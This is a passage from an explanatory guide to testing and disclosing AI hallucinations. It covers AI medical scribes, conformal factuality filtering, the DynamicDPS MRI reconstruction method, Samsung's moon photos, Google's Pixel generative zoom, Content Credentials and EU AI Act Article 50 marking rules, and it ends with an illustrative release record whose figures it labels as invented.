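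Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not fix this. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, as in the fifth step above, did help. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Even the version that caught more missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions, so an automated check that finds none is weak evidence that a note is complete.

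Human notes are a poor substitute for the source. One study used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and every note had at least one significant discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If a tester treats such a note as the truth, an AI scribe's correct statements can be marked as errors. This is the same mistake as using a reconstruction with invented detail as the reference image.

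### Stress tests for speech and text

Ordinary recordings and documents may contain few of the situations where a prior does the most harm, so testers should create those situations deliberately.

**Silence and noise.** The test should include room noise, music and other sounds from the places where people will use the product. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) used 1,810 clips without speech, but only 42 of them were room noise, which is the closest match to a pause in a consultation. Even if a system invented nothing in those 42 clips, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate would be about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clips with no failures, as with inserted lesions. The tester should also insert pauses of different lengths into real speech, because a system that never writes anything would pass a test that contained no speech.

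**Rare details.** The tester records each script in two versions that differ in one detail, such as a common drug and an uncommon one with a similar name. If the system gets the common name wrong in 2 of 100 recordings and the rare name wrong in 15 of 100, it may be replacing the spoken name with one that was more common in its training data. The rare name could also be harder to hear, so a person who has not seen the script should transcribe the same recordings for comparison.

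**Retractions.** A speaker may say something and then correct it. In one consultation from *One note in three*, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two of the three products recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given.

Testers can check whether a summarizer preserves statements that contradict common knowledge. For example, a test document could describe a trial in which a drug for high blood pressure raised it. A faithful summary will repeat this result and attribute it to the trial, though it may add a separate warning that the result is unusual. If the summary reports that the drug lowered blood pressure, the model has replaced the source's claim with what it expected. Testers should also give both versions to any AI judge, because a judge that relies on its own general knowledge may prefer the false one.

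The tester should run each input several times, since the invented part of a transcript can change between runs. Even if the runs agree, they can all be wrong, as with repeated samples of an image.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal calibration to text. Their method removes the least reliable claims from an answer until the rest meet a chosen standard:

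1. Split each calibration answer into claims and have people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Have software give every claim a reliability score. The best method in the study generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim.
4. Sort these cutoffs and choose one for the allowed failure rate, α, by the same ranking rule as for scans.
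5. In a new answer, remove every claim that scores at or below the chosen cutoff, then combine the remaining claims into a text.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, then

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

For a summary, "correct" can mean that the source supports the claim.

Suppose the chosen cutoff is 0.72. In the note about the rash, the claim about its location and duration scores 0.96, the invented examination scores 0.78, and the other three claims score below 0.72. The filtered note would keep one true claim and one false one. This does not break the guarantee, which allows a false claim to remain in up to 10% of notes. The filter also cannot restore the missing allergy, because it only removes text.

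Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4. The table gives approximate results:

| Task | Fully correct answers before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

The biographies improved most but also lost the most content. In one, the filter removed a journalist's date and place of birth and a false claim about award nominations, but kept a useful description of the journalist's career. Each task had only 50 questions, half of them used for calibration. The true success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across calibration sets.

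The proof also assumes that the final text is correct whenever each remaining claim is correct. This assumption can fail when the filter removes a qualifier. Suppose "took warfarin until March" becomes two claims, "took warfarin" and "stopped in March". If the filter removes only the second, a doctor may think the patient still takes the drug. Filtering can also overgeneralize a study's findings by keeping the main result and removing the study's limits.

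In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that answer questions from reference documents. When they set a high standard of accuracy, many answers became empty or uninformative. The usual score can hide this problem because it counts an empty answer as correct. If 40 of 100 answers are empty and 50 of the other 60 are fully correct, the usual score is 90%, but only 83% of the non-empty answers are correct. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

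They also found that the guarantee did not hold up well when new questions differed from the calibration questions or when distracting material was present. In the same study, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

Later work has extended the approach, but these limits remain. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to questions that require several searches, but tests it on sets of only 60 questions and warns that systematic errors by the AI checker can weaken the guarantee. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that raising a threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scoring method.

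## Reducing and disclosing invented content in products

A developer whose tests have found hallucinations can change how the product measures, how it restores or what it shows the user. A buyer usually controls only the settings and the display. Every option has a cost:

| Change | Errors it can reduce | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure more | Errors caused by noise or missing data | A slower scan, a higher radiation dose or a bigger sensor |
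| Restore less strongly | Mainly erased detail | More visible noise or blur |
| Blur or mask doubtful regions | False detail in regions the system can recognize as doubtful | A less useful picture |
| Enforce data consistency | Detail that contradicts the input | Computing time and an accurate forward model |
| Show the original beside the output | Errors that a person can spot by comparing them | The user's time, and storage |

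Only the first option shrinks the feasible set, and its returns diminish quickly. Relative random noise falls with the square root of the signal, so halving the noise in a CT image takes about four times the radiation dose. Phone makers face the same limit. *Pixel 11 camera upgrades include Instant Night Sight and bigger sensors* (Dent, 2026) reports that the Pixel 11 Pro's telephoto sensor gathers 32% more light, which would reduce relative noise by only about 13%.

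Restoring less strongly is easy to try, and the simplest way is to mix the output with the original. For example, if the original has noise of 20 grey levels, a denoiser might remove all of it but also erase a real lesion 40 levels brighter than its surroundings and add a false spot of 50 levels elsewhere. An equal mix of the two images has noise of 10 levels. The lesion returns at 20 levels, which is twice the noise, as it was in the original. But the false spot remains at 25 levels, so it stands out more than the lesion.

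Masking can remove too much, as the trusted-region masks did under a strict limit. Developers can also retrain a model to do better on a hallucination measure. *Hallucination Score* took this approach and lost some pixel accuracy.

Showing the original works well for denoising, where a radiologist can look for the same lesion in the noisy version. It is less useful when an MRI scan collects only an eighth of the usual data, because the reconstruction made without AI may be too distorted to show whether a small cyst is missing from the AI version.

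### DynamicDPS

*Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt to reduce hallucinations through data consistency. DynamicDPS is designed for low-field MRI scanners, which have weaker magnets and produce poorer images. Software can try to convert these into the images a stronger scanner would have made.

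A network trained on pairs of poor and good images does this quickly but may fail when the input is degraded in an unfamiliar way. DynamicDPS treats that network's output as a first guess and corrects it:

1. A U-Net or a GAN called ESRGAN predicts the high-quality image.
2. The software applies the forward model to the prediction and checks how well the result fits the input. If the fit is poor, the correction starts from a noisier stage of the diffusion process, which keeps less of the first guess.
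3. A diffusion model trained only on high-quality scans refines the image step by step. At each step, the software also reduces the mismatch with the input in pixel values, edges and local structure.
4. A search procedure chooses the size of each correction, so that it makes real progress without overshooting.

The researchers tested this on 600 simulated low-field images, made by reducing the contrast and resolution of good scans and blurring them. Some matched the training conditions, while others had lower contrast or coarser resolution.

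| Method | PSNR, familiar inputs | PSNR, unfamiliar inputs | SSIM, unfamiliar inputs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 28 dB | 24 dB | 0.80 | Not reported |
| ESRGAN | 27 dB | 17 dB | 0.76 | Not reported |
| Standard diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) | 27 dB | 26 dB | 0.81 | 196 s |
| DynamicDPS, starting from U-Net | 29 dB | 26 dB | 0.86 | 37 s |
| DynamicDPS, starting from ESRGAN | 29 dB | 26 dB | 0.86 | 38 s |

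The correction made the most difference to ESRGAN on unfamiliar inputs, where a gain of 9 decibels cut the squared error to about an eighth. Starting from the U-Net's guess reduced the number of diffusion steps from 1,000 to 50 but did not make the result more accurate, since a 1,000-step version without a first guess reached 27 decibels on unfamiliar inputs.

Because whole-image scores can miss small false structures, Kim and colleagues also used software to measure the volumes of brain structures. DynamicDPS reduced the volume error by more than 15% in structures such as the thalamus and the hippocampus. These measurements are closer to what a doctor needs, but they do not count hallucinations. For example, a false groove in the cortex would leave the volume of the hippocampus unchanged.

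The evidence is also narrow. The unfamiliar inputs differed in contrast and resolution, but they came from the same collection of scans that the researchers used to train the diffusion model, so the test cannot show what happens to a tumour the model has never seen. For real low-field scans, the paper offers only visual comparisons. It also acknowledges that the method depends on accurate settings for the forward model, which are harder to obtain for a real scanner than for a simulation.

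For errors in the null space, DynamicDPS relies on its diffusion prior being better than the first network's, which is reasonable to hope for but not guaranteed. *CT Reconstruction using Diffusion Posterior Sampling conditioned on a Nonlinear Measurement Model* (2023) acknowledges that a similar method for CT is still subject to hallucinations, even with a detailed physical model of the scanner.

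### Samsung's moon pictures

Phone makers have brought generative restoration to far more people than hospitals have, usually with less explanation. In March 2023, a Reddit user used a Samsung Galaxy phone to photograph a deliberately blurred picture of the moon on a screen, and the phone produced a moon with sharp craters. The blurred picture did not contain that detail, so the phone must have added it.

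Samsung (2023) responded that its Scene Optimizer feature had been able to recognize the moon since the Galaxy S21. When the feature recognizes the moon, the phone combines several frames and applies a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. According to Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims*, the company referred to the dispute only in the last sentence of its response, where it promised to reduce confusion between photographing the real moon and photographing an image of it.

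The test was informative because the user photographed a picture of the moon. If the user had photographed the real moon, nobody could have told whether the lens had recorded the craters or the software had added them. Laptop Mag nevertheless found it believable that using a picture invalidated the test.

The moon is an unusually safe subject for a prior because the same side always faces the Earth, so a phone can draw its craters correctly without having recorded them. The prior is less reliable when the moon's appearance changes, such as during an eclipse. Samsung now has a support page that explains the processing and how to take photographs without it.

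### Google's generative zoom

Google introduced a more general version in 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro. Its zoom, first called Pro Res Zoom and now Pro Zoom, uses a diffusion model to reach 100x. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes the model as the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel's camera app. The company recommends the zoom for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks.

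Google says the phone has a 48-megapixel telephoto camera with a fivefold zoom. At 100x, the picture covers a twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or about 120,000 of its 48 million pixels. Software has to supply 99 of every 100 pixels to fill a 12-megapixel picture from one such crop. Combining several frames helps, but much of the detail still has to come from the software's prior.

The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, extends the range to 120x. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* is fairly open about when the phone uses generative AI. Up to 30x, the phone takes a burst of photographs and uses the natural movement of the hand to gather more real detail. Beyond 30x, it uses generative AI "to rebuild the distant image with new, detail-rich pixels". Users who know about this threshold can be more cautious with photographs taken beyond it.

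Google switches the diffusion model off for people on the Pixel 10 Pro, according to Android Authority, and PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) describes the same restriction on the newer phone. The restriction is sensible because a diffusion model can give the same person a slightly different face each time it runs. But a reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* reported added detail on a woman and faces that looked painted. Ordinary sharpening could also cause this, so the report does not prove that the restriction failed. A tester should check people who are small, partly hidden or facing away, and the objects they hold.

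Reviewers have found both useful and false detail elsewhere in these pictures. In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) could read the sign on a distant building in good light. In the same doorway, the software had added a faint pattern to plain window panes. Text on a can across a dim room and on a distant road sign became gibberish. In a 100x picture from the older phone, a passenger jet had an engine that was not attached to its wing.

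These are informal tests by individual reviewers, so they don't provide error rates, but they suggest that light matters a great deal. Gibberish is less dangerous than a plausible wrong word, because users can tell from it that the camera did not record the text.

The Pixel 10 Pro keeps the original beside the enhanced version and records the use of AI in the file's metadata, according to Android Authority. Even so, after a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, Pixel owners posted remarkably crisp pictures of it as proof of their cameras' quality. Many did not know that the phone had used generative AI, according to *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026). One owner's raw and processed pictures made the difference obvious. Keeping the original lets people check, but a label on the picture itself would reach people who don't know to check.

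### What Content Credentials can show

The metadata on recent Pixel phones follows a standard called Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a signed record of how a device or program made or edited a file. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google implemented it:

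1. The phone creates a cryptographic key inside a security chip.
2. Google's servers certify the key after checking that the request came from a genuine phone and a registered app.
3. The camera app attaches a description of how it made the picture and signs it. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link a person's photographs.
4. If someone later edits the picture in Google Photos, that app adds a record of the edit.

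A valid credential can show which app signed the file, whether that app reported using AI, and whether anyone has altered the file since, but not whether the scene was real. If someone photographs a fake picture on a screen, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. The credential also doesn't show which details the software invented or whether they are correct. Lynch and Hanna point out that the credential's security depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

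Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials, and some programs and websites discard metadata when they save or compress a picture. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe metadata marks as "less robust" and encourage online platforms to preserve marks but do not require it. A watermark hidden in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID, can survive some of these changes.

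A missing credential is therefore weak evidence about a file's origin, because the file may come from an older camera or someone may have sent it through an app that removed the record. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI content assume that anything unlabeled is genuine. For this reason, Google attaches credentials to ordinary JPEG photographs as well as to AI-edited ones.

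### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment of 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

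The obligation does not apply if a system only assists with standard editing, or if it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 give examples but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

| System | Does the output need a mark? | Basis in the guidelines |
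|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Usually not | Exempt if the meaning and substance stay the same |
| Image reconstruction in a medical device | No | Listed as exempt |
| Generative zoom | Unclear | Not named |
| Transcript of a conversation | No | Listed as exempt |
| Summary | Yes | Listed as a change of meaning |

A denoiser that removes grain from a holiday picture is clearly exempt from Article 50(2) marking. The guidelines also exempt reconstruction within medical devices as a category, even though a denoiser that erases a tumour changes the meaning of the image. Their examples are annotations, outlines and heatmaps, which overlay a scan without altering the anatomy. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an Article 50(2) mark to show that a neural network helped to make a scan.

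A company could argue that a generative zoom is exempt because the list includes "sharpening for enhanced clarity" and filling in pixels for the same purpose. But the guidelines also say that standard editing "does not involve generating new content", and Google itself advertises its zoom as generating new pixels. The second exception depends on whether the result changes what the picture means. Sharper feathers on a bird probably do not change the meaning, but a different word on a sign does.

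No one can predict which of these the phone will produce, so the safer reading is that every picture the generative model has processed needs a mark. Pictures made with only ordinary interpolation or multi-frame zoom would not need one.

Summaries are the easiest case because the guidelines list them among the outputs that require marking. An AI scribe's clinical note would probably count as a summary. The exemption for transcripts is harder to justify, because it assumes that transcription does not alter the meaning of a conversation, but Whisper sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

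Article 50(2) does not require a visible label, even where it applies. Article 50(4) requires professional users to disclose deepfakes visibly, but a private person who posts an enhanced eclipse picture has no such duty. A mark also does not indicate whether content is accurate, since a faithful summary and a false one receive the same mark.

### A release record for a generative zoom

Developers can tell users more than the law requires by publishing a short record of what they tested. The following example, with invented figures, is for an imaginary phone zoom that uses a generative model between 30x and 120x.

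The company measured its error rates by photographing 300 scenes for each feature, both from a distance and close up, with the close-ups serving as references. Two reviewers compared each pair without knowing which model version had produced the enhanced picture.

| Feature | Pictures with the error | Rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in daylight changed to a different readable word | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
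| Sign in dim light changed to a different readable word | 42 of 300 | 14% | 18% |
| Pattern added to a plain wall or window | 60 of 300 | 20% | 24% |
| Small animal removed | 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Generative model applied to a person | 1 of 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The company decided that 14% was too high. The phone now switches the generative model off in dim light and saves a blurrier picture instead. The rest of the record reads:

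| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 3.1, with the default camera settings |
| Permitted uses | Personal pictures of wildlife, landscapes and buildings |
| Uses not permitted | Identifying people, reading number plates, inspecting damage, and legal evidence |
| Untested conditions | Rain, haze, eclipses, fast-moving subjects, and writing in non-Latin alphabets |
| Original retained | Yes, as a separate file that opens when the user presses and holds the enhanced picture |
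| Visible label | "AI added detail to this picture. Text and small features may be wrong." |
| Machine-readable label | Content Credentials and a watermark in the pixels |
| Next test | Before any change to the model, the lens or the low-light cutoff |

The rates matter differently to different users, which a single overall rate would hide. False patterns on one wall in five may not bother a tourist, but they would make the zoom useless to a surveyor looking for cracks.
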